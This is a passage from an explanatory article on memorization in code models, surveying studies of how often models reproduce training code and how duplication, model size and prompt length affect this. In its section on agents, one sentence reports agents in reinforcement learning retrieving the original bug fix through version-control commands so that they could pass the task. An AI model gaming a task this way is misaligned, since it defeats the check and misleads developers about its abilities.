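# How much of a code model's behavior is recall rather than generalization

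## What recall and generalization mean for a code model

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or edits programs. Some are built only for code, while others are general-purpose models that also write prose. Early code models completed the line a programmer was typing, and completion is still a major use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that plain completion accounts for more than 70% of the occasions on which Microsoft's editing assistant could propose a change. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shift toward code models that also work as agents. These models explore a repository (the files and history of a software project), make the necessary changes, run the project's tests and try again when something fails.

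Every code model learns from existing code, and it can produce a correct program in broadly two ways, recall and generalization. Recall is reproducing something specific from the training data. Generalization is applying learned patterns to solve a problem whose solution was not in the training data. Most real output mixes the two. Memorization is the storage of specific training examples in the model, which recall makes visible.

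### Training and decoding

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a longer name. Given the opening of a file, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. At this stage, a perfect output is an exact copy of the training file.

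Code models train mostly on public code. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, described how they prepared this code for a family of open models. They took GitHub repositories from the Software Heritage archive, discarded files that other software had generated, and kept one file from each group of near-duplicates. This left more than 900 billion distinct tokens for the largest model, which has 15 billion parameters and was trained on the data for at most five passes. A model of that size cannot store 900 billion tokens verbatim, so much of its improvement during training has to come from patterns that many files share.

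The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent training sequence. The model first trains on code in 370 programming languages, learning to predict the next token and to fill in a missing span from the text on either side. It is then fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples of the behavior the developers want. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a computer runs the attempts against unit tests (small checks that code returns the right outputs), and training reinforces the attempts that pass. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), the reward depends only on whether a test script passes, so a passing solution earns the same reward whether the model composed it or recalled it.

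Few developers publish the data from all these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does, and it also releases intermediate versions of the model. This makes the Olmo family valuable for research on recall, because anyone can search the training data for a suspicious output.

A trained model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a decoding rule picks one, and that token is added to the text before the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output, which is useful in experiments. Deployed models usually sample, which means picking the next token at random according to the probabilities. The decoding rule affects how much recall an experimenter sees. If a model gives each token of a fifty-token training passage a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding reproduces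 the passage every time, while sampling reproduces it in about 36% of attempts (0.98^50). At 0.9 per token, greedy decoding still reproduces it every time, but sampling does so only about once in 200 attempts.

### A scale from recall to generalization

Suppose that a single public repository holds this function, which prices a parcel in cents:

```python
def parcel_fee(weight_kg):
    # half a kilo started is half a kilo paid, even on Sundays
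    units = math.ceil(weight_kg * 2)
    return 340 + 55 * units
```

A model that receives the first line and outputs the rest token for token has produced a verbatim copy. If the only change is `steps` in place of `units`, the copy is near-verbatim. Researchers have to choose a threshold for how similar a near-verbatim copy must be. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share.

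The model might instead write a loop that starts from 340 and adds 55 for each half-kilo until the weight runs out. Little of the original text remains, but the function returns the same fees, and nobody could guess 340 and 55 from the name `parcel_fee`. This is functional memorization, in which the model reproduces the behavior of a specific training function using different code. Meeus and colleagues found a real case in which a training function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model restructured the code completely and still matched the original's behavior on 80% of test inputs. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, matched on none.

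Suppose a user describes a different carrier's tariff, for which no public code exists. To round up, the model needs `math.ceil`. It has to recall that name, because Python's designers happened to choose it and no reasoning about parcels would produce it. But the model is recalling a fact that appears in countless files rather than any particular program.

Further along the scale, the user asks for a program that packs forty items into parcels of at most 20 kilos while keeping the total fee low. A decent answer is to sort the items from heaviest to lightest and put each into the first parcel with room. Textbooks teach that method, but applying it to this tariff and weight limit is new. At the far end, the model would devise a packing method that no textbook, paper or repository contains.

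The line between recall and generalization depends partly on who is asking. The loop with 340 and 55 may be harmless to a lawyer tracing copied text, but to the owner of a confidential tariff it is already a leak. Someone who scores models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, needs to know whether the solution was in the training data in any wording. Under the definitions above, which follow the benchmark scorer's standard, all three versions of `parcel_fee` count as recall, the packing program counts as generalization, and `math.ceil` is a recalled part inside a general solution.

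No single percentage can measure how much of a model's behavior is recall, partly because one short program can contain a recalled name, a stock loop and an original formula, and there is no agreed way to add them up. The result also depends on how recall is detected. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that Meeus and colleagues flagged for behaving like the training code, and 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. Any figure also depends on what the model had to write, since a test made of license headers would make almost any model appear to be mostly copying.

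Agents complicate this distinction because they can look things up. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team found agents using version-control commands to retrieve the original fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. An agent that does this copies the fix from a disk or a network, so the result is neither recall nor generalization.

### Why a match need not be a memory

Output that matches training data is evidence of recall if a model that had never trained on the passage would be unlikely to produce it. The ten tokens of `for i in range(0, n):` surely occur in a model's training data many thousands of times, but a match is not evidence of recall, because any Python programmer who wanted to count from 0 to n − 1 might type the same line. A match on the fifty or so tokens of `parcel_fee` is evidence of recall, because nothing in the task calls for Sundays and a model that had never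 trained on the passage almost certainly would not write the comment.

The length of a matching passage is only a rough guide to how likely a model was to produce it without having seen it in training. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models completed passages word for word that their training data did not contain in that form. Several were long but predictable from their openings, such as consecutive dates, the alphabet, and the American presidents with their terms of office. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes three cases: models recite sequences that the training data repeated often, reconstruct templates that follow a predictable pattern, and recollect sequences that they met rarely. An odd comment from one repository can only be recollection, so it is much better evidence of a particular source than a loop header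 or a license.

Recall and generalization are harder to tell apart on short tasks, because a short task may have only one natural solution. Asked to test whether a word is a palindrome, many Python programmers will compare the string with its reverse. In *SWHForest*, Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) searched a large sample of public Python for functions with the same grammatical structure as the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used benchmarks of short programming tasks. They found matches for 15 of 164 HumanEval tasks and 227 of 496 MBPP tasks. On inspection, 10 of the 15 HumanEval matches did the same job as the reference solution, as did 39 of 50 sampled MBPP matches. The rest of the inspected matches were generic one-liners. Even a genuine match doesn't show whether a model that solves the task is reproducing the public version or would have written the same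 code without it.

Text similarity cannot determine whether a model recalled a piece of code or generalized to it. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for code in general, many implementations can do the same job, and a similarity score may fail to distinguish a memorized implementation from a learned concept. A better test compares the model with a reference model that is as similar as possible but did not train on the code in question.

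### Why public code repeats

Programmers copy library files into their own projects, fork (duplicate) whole repositories to modify them, and paste the same license notice at the top of every file. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. Among the distinct files under permissive licenses, 38.6% were near-duplicates of others. Forks alone do not explain the duplication. For *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) excluded forks and still found only about 85 million unique files among 428 million.

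*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) found several kinds of near-duplicates in existing research datasets. The JavaScript ones were mostly different versions of the same file or configuration files with different values. The Java ones included exact copies and boilerplate, meaning routine code that a language or framework requires, and many of the C# ones were files that other programs had generated. Smaller pieces of code are duplicated too. Four of the ten most duplicated blocks in *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) came from a single file in Python's standard library, which people had copied into other projects.

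Models repeat some of their training data in their output. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested whether a small Olmo model, given the first 25 tokens of a document from its training data, would produce the next 25 exactly. It did so for many documents, especially licenses and other boilerplate.

Developers therefore deduplicate training data, removing repeated or nearly repeated items, but the usual methods compare text and miss much of the repetition. A text comparison can treat a function that returns a field called `x` and one that returns a field called `y` as different, though they are the same function for most purposes. Pennino and colleagues took a collection of already deduplicated files, stripped out names and constants, and compared only grammatical structure. Excluding trivially small definitions, they found that 4.4% of definitions in C and 33.8% in Java had a structure that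 recurred more than 100 times. Most of these were constructors, which set up an object, or accessors, which read or set one of its fields.

Test sets can also contain duplicates of training data. Allamanis warned that a model that has memorized these duplicates can appear to generalize. The presence of benchmark questions, answers or close equivalents in training data is now called contamination. Lozhkov and colleagues tried to prevent it by deleting files that contained HumanEval or MBPP solutions, but they matched the text with spaces removed, so a copy with a renamed variable could escape the check. Another safeguard is to test a model on problems written after its training cutoff, the date after which its developers added nothing to its training data (30 September 2025 for the pretraining data of Qwen3-Coder-Next). Those problems cannot have been in the training data, although older equivalents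 might have been. With either safeguard, the usual score is the pass rate, the share of problems for which the model's code, whether recalled or original, passes the tests. Pass rates are for one attempt unless stated otherwise.

### Why learning can require memorizing

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) showed that for many kinds of data, the best possible learner has to memorize some of the oddities in its training data. Classical learning theory, by contrast, treats a model that fits every oddity as having failed to find the pattern.

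His argument concerns classification, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations (birds of different species, from different angles) whose frequencies have a long tail: a few are common and very many are rare. Some subpopulations will therefore appear exactly once in a sample of n examples. The learner cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, so it either memorizes the label or fails to learn it. Memorizing gains nothing if the subpopulation is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, but it helps if the frequency is around 1/n, because another member is then quite likely to appear in a future sample of the same size. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorize both kinds to keep the useful ones, which together have a noticeable effect on accuracy in long-tailed data.

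Feldman puts a price on refusing:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-offs that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the sample. His example has 50,000 subpopulations and a sample of 50,000, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the sample comes from subpopulations that appear only once, and each of these points that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten classes, a learner that does not memorize has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is roughly 15%.

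Code is plausibly distributed the same way, with a few libraries appearing everywhere and many file formats and in-house conventions appearing once or twice. Suppose one repository in the training data shows that an obscure library takes its arguments in an unusual order. A model that remembers this order can write a correct new program with the library, where it would otherwise follow the common order and get it wrong. Writing the new program is generalization, but it depends on a memorized example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorizing rare items helps a model handle new combinations of them.

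It is less certain how far the theorem applies to code models, because it covers labels and a code model produces long sequences. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorizing can hurt when many of the examples are wrong. The argument also doesn't justify verbatim recall of whole files. To use the obscure library correctly, a model needs to know the order of a function's arguments, which is a very small part of the file.

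## How often code models reproduce their training code

Published rates of verbatim recall in code models range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to more than half of the passages tested. They differ so much mainly because they are shares of different things. The low figure is a share of the suggestions that an early version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, made to programmers at work. The high figure comes from researchers who gave a model the openings of passages that appeared several times in its training data. This is a form of extraction, which means prompting a model so that it outputs training data.

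Many of the models in these studies are several years old, so their reproduction rates are out of date. Newer measurements mostly cover open models, because properly confirming that output was copied requires access to the training data.

### Sampling from an empty prompt

A simple way to look for recall is to run a model without a prompt and compare its output with its training data. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* with CodeParrot, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 5 million Python files. They generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each and found 40,125 different snippets that also appeared in the training files. About 57% of the outputs contained memorized code.

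The 40,125 figure is a count of snippets rather than a rate, and it depends on how much the researchers sampled. Raising the length limit to 1,024 tokens increased it to 61,787. Ten million outputs gave more than 8 million different snippets, which is fewer per output than in the smaller sample because later outputs increasingly repeated earlier snippets. The 57% figure is a rate, but it applies only to long outputs generated without a prompt.

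Yang and colleagues searched for exact clones, meaning code identical to the training text down to comments and spacing. They counted only clones of at least six lines, since a line like `a = 1` is common. This rule misses copies with small edits, and it counts coincidental matches, such as six import statements in their customary order. They had no reference model, so they could not separate coincidences from recall.

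The researchers then sorted 381 of the snippets by hand, enough to estimate shares to within about five percentage points. Of these, 277 contained documentation, 239 contained program logic, and many contained both. The documentation was mostly license and copyright notices (216 snippets), and more than half of the snippets with logic contained import statements (129), which only name the libraries that a file uses. An empty prompt makes this material more likely because files begin with licenses and imports. The outputs also included 914 email addresses and 25 keys that matched the training data.

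When Yang and colleagues instead supplied function headers from files outside the training data, the copied material changed. In a new sample of 381 copied snippets, the number with method calls rose from 25 to 60, and the number with exception handling rose from 9 to 32. Many of the copies were still licenses, because the model would finish the function and then start another file. The researchers took the change as a sign that models may reproduce a good deal of training code for real users, who also tend to write a header and let the model continue. But these counts only describe what the copies contained. Estimating how often users receive copied code would also require the number of outputs without copies.

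A smaller version of CodeParrot, with 110 million parameters and the same training data, produced 23,574 snippets under the same conditions. About 43% of its outputs contained memorized code. The larger model copied more but performed only slightly better on HumanEval, passing 3.8% of tasks against 3.6% for the smaller one. Both models are so weak by current standards that their memorization rates are poor evidence of how much a competent model copies.

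Yang and colleagues also checked two stronger models that companies had deployed, StarCoder and Meta's InCoder. They could not search the full training data of either, so they generated 20,000 outputs from each, ranked them by a score that tends to pick out memorized code, and searched GitHub by hand for the top 100. They found matching public code for 81 of InCoder's top 100 and 75 of StarCoder's. These rates do not apply to each model's output as a whole, because the 100 were selected as the most likely to be memorized, and the other 19,900 might contain many copies or few. A match on GitHub also does not prove that the file was in the training data.

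### Prompting with the start of a passage

Extraction more often starts from a known passage. The researcher gives the model the beginning and checks whether it outputs the rest. The best-known result for code comes from Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, who extracted 47% of their test passages from CodeGen-16B-Mono, a 16-billion-parameter model specialized in Python. What the 47% means depends on how they chose the passages:

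1. They collected Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and took random passages of 150 tokens from them.
2. They gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to a smaller model of the same family, CodeGen-2B-Mono, and kept the passage only if that model completed the last 50.
3. From the passages that survived, they drew 1,000 at random and removed the first 50 tokens of each, which left a prompt of 50 tokens and an answer of 50.

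Every test passage therefore came from a much-copied file and had already been completed by a smaller, related model. The 47% is the share of those passages that the larger model completed from a shorter prompt. If one candidate in fifty passed the second step, the 47% would amount to about 1% of the candidates, plus any that only the larger model could complete. The test excluded code with fewer than five copies, which includes most of what a company would worry about leaking.

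CodeGen-2B-Mono, the model used to select the 1,000 passages, completed all of them during selection but only 30.3% when given half the prompt. CodeParrot completed 31.4% with the shorter prompt, while InCoder, which is about the same size, completed 11.5%.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared these results with those of a similar test on passages of ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English writing. Pythia-6.9B, an open general-purpose model, completed 72.8% of the text passages, and the researchers concluded that code models memorize less than text models do. The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The two sets of passages had been filtered with different models. Each opening in the text test was also guaranteed to have only one continuation in the training data. The code test had no such guarantee, so a model could output a genuine continuation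 from another file and get no credit for it. For several of the code models, nobody outside the developer knew whether the training data included the passages.

A newer study, *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025), avoids some of these difficulties. It tested StarCoder2, whose training data is public, on 1,000 Java passages. These were drawn at random from passages with more than three duplicates in the training data, rather than by using a model to pick easy ones. The 15-billion-parameter version completed the next 50 tokens exactly for 45.5% of the passages when given 100 tokens, and for 54.9% when given 250. These rates apply to repeated Java code, which is still a selected group, but a much more clearly defined one.

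Even so, an exact completion need not come from the file being tested. Salerno and colleagues also collected Java files under licenses that StarCoder2's developers had excluded, and removed near-duplicates of the training files. The 15-billion-parameter model had presumably never trained on the remaining files, but before any further training it could already complete 30.0% of their repeated passages. Shared license text probably explains part of this, since thousands of otherwise different files have the same header, and removing near-duplicate files does not remove it. A good part of the 45.5% may therefore have little to do with the particular files tested. Subtracting 30.0 from 45.5 would not give a rate of true recall, however, because the two sets of passages differ.

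Rates fall much further when researchers select code for its logic, regardless of how many copies exist. Meeus and colleagues sampled functions of 10 to 50 lines that another language model had judged to contain meaningful logic. Given a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of preceding context, OLMo 3 32B, a 2025 model, reproduced 1.6% of Python functions from one collection near-verbatim. An earlier version that had not yet trained on that collection reproduced 1.2%. Across the study's models and languages, between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions were reproduced near-verbatim only by the version that had trained on them. Some of the drop in rates occurs because reproducing a whole function is harder than reproducing 50 tokens. Still, a figure near 1% is a better guide than one near 50% to how readily a model will return a typical piece of substantial training code.

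### What kinds of code come back

Al-Kaswan et al. and Salerno et al. both sorted their test passages by type of content. The table shows the share of each type that the largest model in each study completed exactly. Prompts were 50 tokens long for CodeGen and 100 for StarCoder2.

| Content of the passage | CodeGen-16B-Mono (Python) | StarCoder2-15B (Java) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 93 of 135 (69%) | 133 of 164 (81%) |
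| Licenses | 7 of 13 (54%) | 94 of 124 (76%) |
| Program logic | 296 of 679 (44%) | 136 of 388 (35%) |
| Documentation | 38 of 86 (44%) | 52 of 173 (30%) |
| Tests | 37 of 87 (43%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Stored data ranks highest in both columns. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that such passages are dense with information and hard to generalize about, so a model memorizes them instead. A model can often predict the next line of a loop from the lines above it, but it can't predict the next entry in a list of product codes from the earlier ones. The smallest CodeGen model in the Python series, with about 350 million parameters, fits this explanation. It completed 38% of the data passages but only 6% of the program logic passages.

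*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* sorts reproduced passages another way, into recitations, reconstructions and recollections. It studies the Pythia models, which trained on both code and prose, and counts a passage as memorized if a model given its first 32 tokens outputs the next 32 exactly. A memorized passage is a recitation if the training data holds at least six copies of it, and a reconstruction if it repeats a short pattern or counts upward in regular steps, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". All other memorized passages are recollections.

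Recitation accounted for most memorized passages at every model size, and the recited code was largely web boilerplate in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Models reconstructed code more often than prose. Recollection grew from 4.49% of memorized passages in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). This growth would matter a great deal for code, because a rare passage is much more likely than a license to be someone's private work or the answer to a test question. But recollection includes whatever doesn't fit the other categories, and much of the recollected code followed templates that the simple rules for reconstruction had missed.

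Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that recollection is a separate phenomenon. They tested whether a second network could tell the categories apart using the model's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. The network should be able to do this if the categories involve different mechanisms, but it did poorly. With unmemorized passages as a fourth category, the F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) for the worst-recognized category was only 64.7%, and recollection was the hardest to recognize. A simpler division into guessed, recalled and unmemorized passages scored 89.0%. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but the simpler division also beat the best four-way alternative after an adjustment for chance.

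The older division is still useful because a rare passage points to a particular source, even if the mechanism is the same. The more serious finding for interpreting extraction rates is that a significant proportion of extractable passages fall into the guessed category, where the prompt already determines about half or more of the continuation. A plain exact-match rate includes these passages.

### Functions under license

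*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) bases its test for copied code on "striking similarity", a standard that courts use to infer copying when they have no proof that the defendant saw the original work. The two works must be so alike as to rule out independent creation.

They set the standard with WizardCoder, a model with public training data, by asking it to complete 10,000 Python functions that it had trained on and 10,000 that it had not. Some completions of the unseen functions had a perfect similarity score, so similarity alone could not show that the model had copied its training code. The researchers therefore required four conditions. The original function must have more than ten lines and a minimum number of branches, the output must score above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity, and the output and the original must share at least one identical comment.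 Of the functions that WizardCoder had trained on, 24 (0.24%) met the standard, and none of the unseen ones did. In a new sample of the same size, 31 of the functions it had trained on met the standard, and again none of the unseen ones did.

The benchmark has 4,187 licensed functions from widely reused files, half of which appear in 54 or more projects. Xu and colleagues gave 14 models everything before each function's body, including the imports and the written description, and asked them to write the body. The share of strikingly similar answers ranged from zero to 2.17%. Among the strongest coding models of the time, the share was 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1.12% for GPT-4o and 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

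These conditions favor recall, since the functions are popular and the prompt is the original context, yet the rates are low. This is partly because Xu and colleagues set a strict standard to avoid false accusations. In one of their examples, WizardCoder produced a near-copy of a 27-line function, with a similarity of 0.88. It did not count because the function had too few branches and the two versions shared no comment. Copied code with rewritten comments could be missed in the same way. The rates are therefore minimums for this set of functions.

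The models were less reliable at naming the license of functions they had closely reproduced. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was never right. For copyleft licenses, which require derived software to carry the same terms, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any correct answers, and it had just five such cases.

### Suggestions in everyday programming

The oldest and most detailed study of an assistant in daily use is GitHub (2021), which examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot made to employees during an internal trial. An automatic filter looked for overlaps of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting each bracket or comma as a word and ignoring spacing. An average line has about ten such words, so the threshold was roughly six lines, much like the one Yang and colleagues used. The filter flagged 473 suggestions, or about 0.1%.

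A GitHub engineer then went through them by hand and removed near-repeats of the same case, which left 185. Of these, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code with hardly any other natural way to write it. The remaining 41 were recitations, about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a programmer used Copilot with Python. All 41 pieces of code appeared in at least ten different files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

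The company was studying its own product, and its employees may not program as other people do. But it published the matched passages, so others can sort them differently. Even counting all 185 distinct cases, the rate is only about one in 2,450 suggestions.

GitHub (2023) announced a Copilot feature that compares a suggestion and the code around it against an index of public code on GitHub. Users can block matching suggestions or see where the matching code appears. According to GitHub's current documentation, matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions.

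This does not establish a tenfold rise since 2021. "Less than one percent" is only an upper limit, and the current check works on about 150 characters, a few lines at most, so it will catch more commonplace code. No one manually removes matches such as lists of prime numbers. The index covers public GitHub repositories rather than the model's training data, so it can miss code that the model learned elsewhere. For inline suggestions, the feature reports matches only when the user accepts the code unaltered.

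Copilot's documentation describes matches in chat as infrequent but gives no percentage. It gives no rate for the cloud agent, whose session logs flag matching code. A rate per suggestion is a poor guide to how many agent sessions leave copied code in the project, because an agent can write far more code in a session than an inline suggestion contains.

### Why everyday rates are so much lower

Much of the difference between extraction studies and ordinary use comes from the choice of passages. Extraction studies test code that researchers already know is in the training data, often in many copies. Programmers are usually writing code whose exact continuation isn't in any training file, so the model may have nothing to reproduce.

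How much training data a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared different prompts on the same models, including OLMo 3 32B, and searched the full training data for every output. Some prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents, and others were ordinary sentences absent from the training data. The longest run of tokens that an output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens after training prompts, depending on the model and corpus, and 13 to 18 after ordinary sentences. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs after training prompts were at least 50 tokens long and appeared whole in a training document, compared with at most 0.03% after ordinary sentences.

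With no prompt, or with a single common word, the models reproduced about as much as they did after a training prompt, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and corpus. Most of what they reproduced was licenses, code and templates that appeared many times in the training data. This helps explain why CodeParrot copied so much when it had no prompt. It is also consistent with GitHub's 2021 finding that Copilot quoted training code mostly near the top of files that were still almost empty. Deeper in a file, the programmer's own names and functions create a context that no training file shares. GitHub later changed Copilot to wait for a minimum amount of content before suggesting anything.

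Barmina and colleagues used everyday sentences rather than programming requests, so their figures don't transfer directly to coding assistants. Some ordinary requests come close to extraction by accident. One of the 2021 recitations came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which students had uploaded in many variations, so another student starting that assignment would unknowingly supply an extraction prompt.

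Output length also affects how often matches occur. An inline suggestion may be a line or two, while Yang and colleagues let CodeParrot write up to 512 tokens, which leaves more room for a six-line match. GitHub's 60-word count included code that the user had already typed, which reduced this difference but could not remove it.

Assistants usually run on models that were trained further after learning from raw code, and this further training can suppress recall. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B on 20,000 new Java files and repeated their test. With a 100-token prompt, the share of original training passages that the model completed fell from 45.5% to 15.5%. The rate fell most for licenses, from 76% to 12%, while for stored data it fell from 81% to 29%. A 250-token prompt raised the overall rate to 23.5%, so the model still contained some of the passages it had failed to complete.

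## How duplication, model size and prompt length affect reproduction

How much of its training data a model reproduces depends strongly on prompt length, model size, and how many times a passage appears in that data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured all three effects on general-purpose models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues later adapted its test for code.

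### The prefix test

Carlini and colleagues call a passage extractable with k tokens of context if the model, decoding greedily, outputs it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. In their main experiments, every passage was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. They tested the GPT-Neo family, four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They list open-source code among the Pile's sources but don't report its share or separate results for code.

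A random sample of the Pile would contain very few passages that are repeated many times, so the researchers drew equal numbers of sequences from each level of duplication. In one group of 1,000 sequences, each appeared 6 to 8 times, and in another, each appeared 724 to 861 times. Sampling at ten sequence lengths gave about 500,000 sequences in total. The sample has a much larger share of repeated text than the Pile, so its absolute rates mean little, but it shows how the rates change.

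All three relations had roughly the same form:

share of passages reproduced ≈ a + b × log₁₀(x)

Here x is the number of parameters, copies or prompt tokens. The slope b is the percentage points gained each time x grows tenfold, and a sets the height of the line. Doubling x therefore adds the same number of points whatever its starting value.

The fitted line for model size rises 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or nearly 6 points with each doubling. The model with 1.3 billion parameters reproduced 40% of the passages. Starting from that figure, the line predicts about 53% for the 6-billion-parameter model, which is 4.6 times as large (40 + 19 × log₁₀ 4.6), and about 21% for the smallest model, which is roughly a tenth the size of the 1.3-billion one. The fit was almost perfect, but it rests on four models, and the line can't continue forever because it would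 reach 100% just short of 2 trillion parameters.

Longer prompts had a similar effect. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, a gain of about 10 points per doubling. The model was the same in both cases, so a test with short prompts misses much of what a model has memorized. For code, the gains may level off sooner. When Salerno and colleagues lengthened their Java prompts from 100 to 250 tokens in steps of 50, StarCoder2-15B's reproduction rate rose by 5.1 points, then 3.0, then 1.3. These gains shrank faster than they would on a log-linear curve.

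A larger model might complete more passages simply because it guesses better. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar sizes trained on different web text. The largest GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the similarly sized GPT-Neo, and the passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. GPT-2's rate also did not grow with model size, so most of the growth in GPT-Neo was memorization. This control is weaker for code, because GPT-2 trained on web pages popular on Reddit and had probably seen less code than GPT-Neo. A better-trained code model might have guessed more of the code passages without having seen them.

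In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) also tested 100,000 sequences drawn at random from the Pile. Given 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of them, the smallest completed 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%. On ordinary training text, GPT-Neo's 48-fold increase in size added only 3 percentage points, while the trend in the duplicated sample would predict 32.

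The effect of size also holds only among models with similar training. The OPT models were trained on deduplicated data that partly overlapped with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the deduplication or the different training data caused this.

### What removing duplicates does

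If copies make a passage easier to extract, removing them should reduce recall. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. The first version was the original. For the second, they removed documents that closely resembled others. For the third, they deleted the extra copies of any repeated run of 50 tokens, even from the middle of a document.

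Each model generated 100,000 outputs without a prompt. For the model trained for one pass on the original data, 1.926% of output tokens belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing similar documents from the data reduced this to 0.189%, and removing repeated passages reduced it to 0.138%. Neither method made the models worse at predicting new text.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found a similar effect in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* when they took a million outputs from each of two of these models. The model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training sequences, and the one trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

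They also found that a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in unprompted output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the model reproduced its training data in proportion, the sequence would appear only ten times as often. This is compatible with the gentler curve that Carlini and colleagues found, because they measured the share of passages that a model completes when given the right prompt, and that share can't exceed 100%. Without a prompt, a passage has to come up by chance among everything else the model might write, so its frequency can vary over a much wider range.

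These experiments provide little direct evidence about code. C4's developers had filtered code out of the dataset, and Kandpal and colleagues said it was unclear whether duplication was the main cause of extraction from models trained on source code. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether duplication affects code and prose differently.

The fine-tuning experiment by Salerno and colleagues provides some evidence for code. They fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2 for three epochs on 20,000 Java files, few enough to count the copies of every passage. They then tested 1,000 passages at each level of duplication with 100-token prompts. The table shows the share of passages each model completed exactly and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points over the same model before fine-tuning.

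| Copies in the fine-tuning data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% (+2.5) | 6.1% (+4.2) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| 2 | 23.7% (+17.2) | 23.8% (+18.1) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
| 3 | 45.1% (+32.9) | 45.0% (+34.8) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
| More than 3 | 63.1% (+36.8) | 57.8% (+32.9) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

A second copy made a large difference at every model size. Some of that difference may come from the kind of text that gets copied, since the rows contain different passages. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model could already complete 120 of the passages with three copies, and 107 of those were licenses. But the gains in brackets exclude what the models could complete before fine-tuning, and they also rise steeply from one copy to three.

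### Why repeated passages survive

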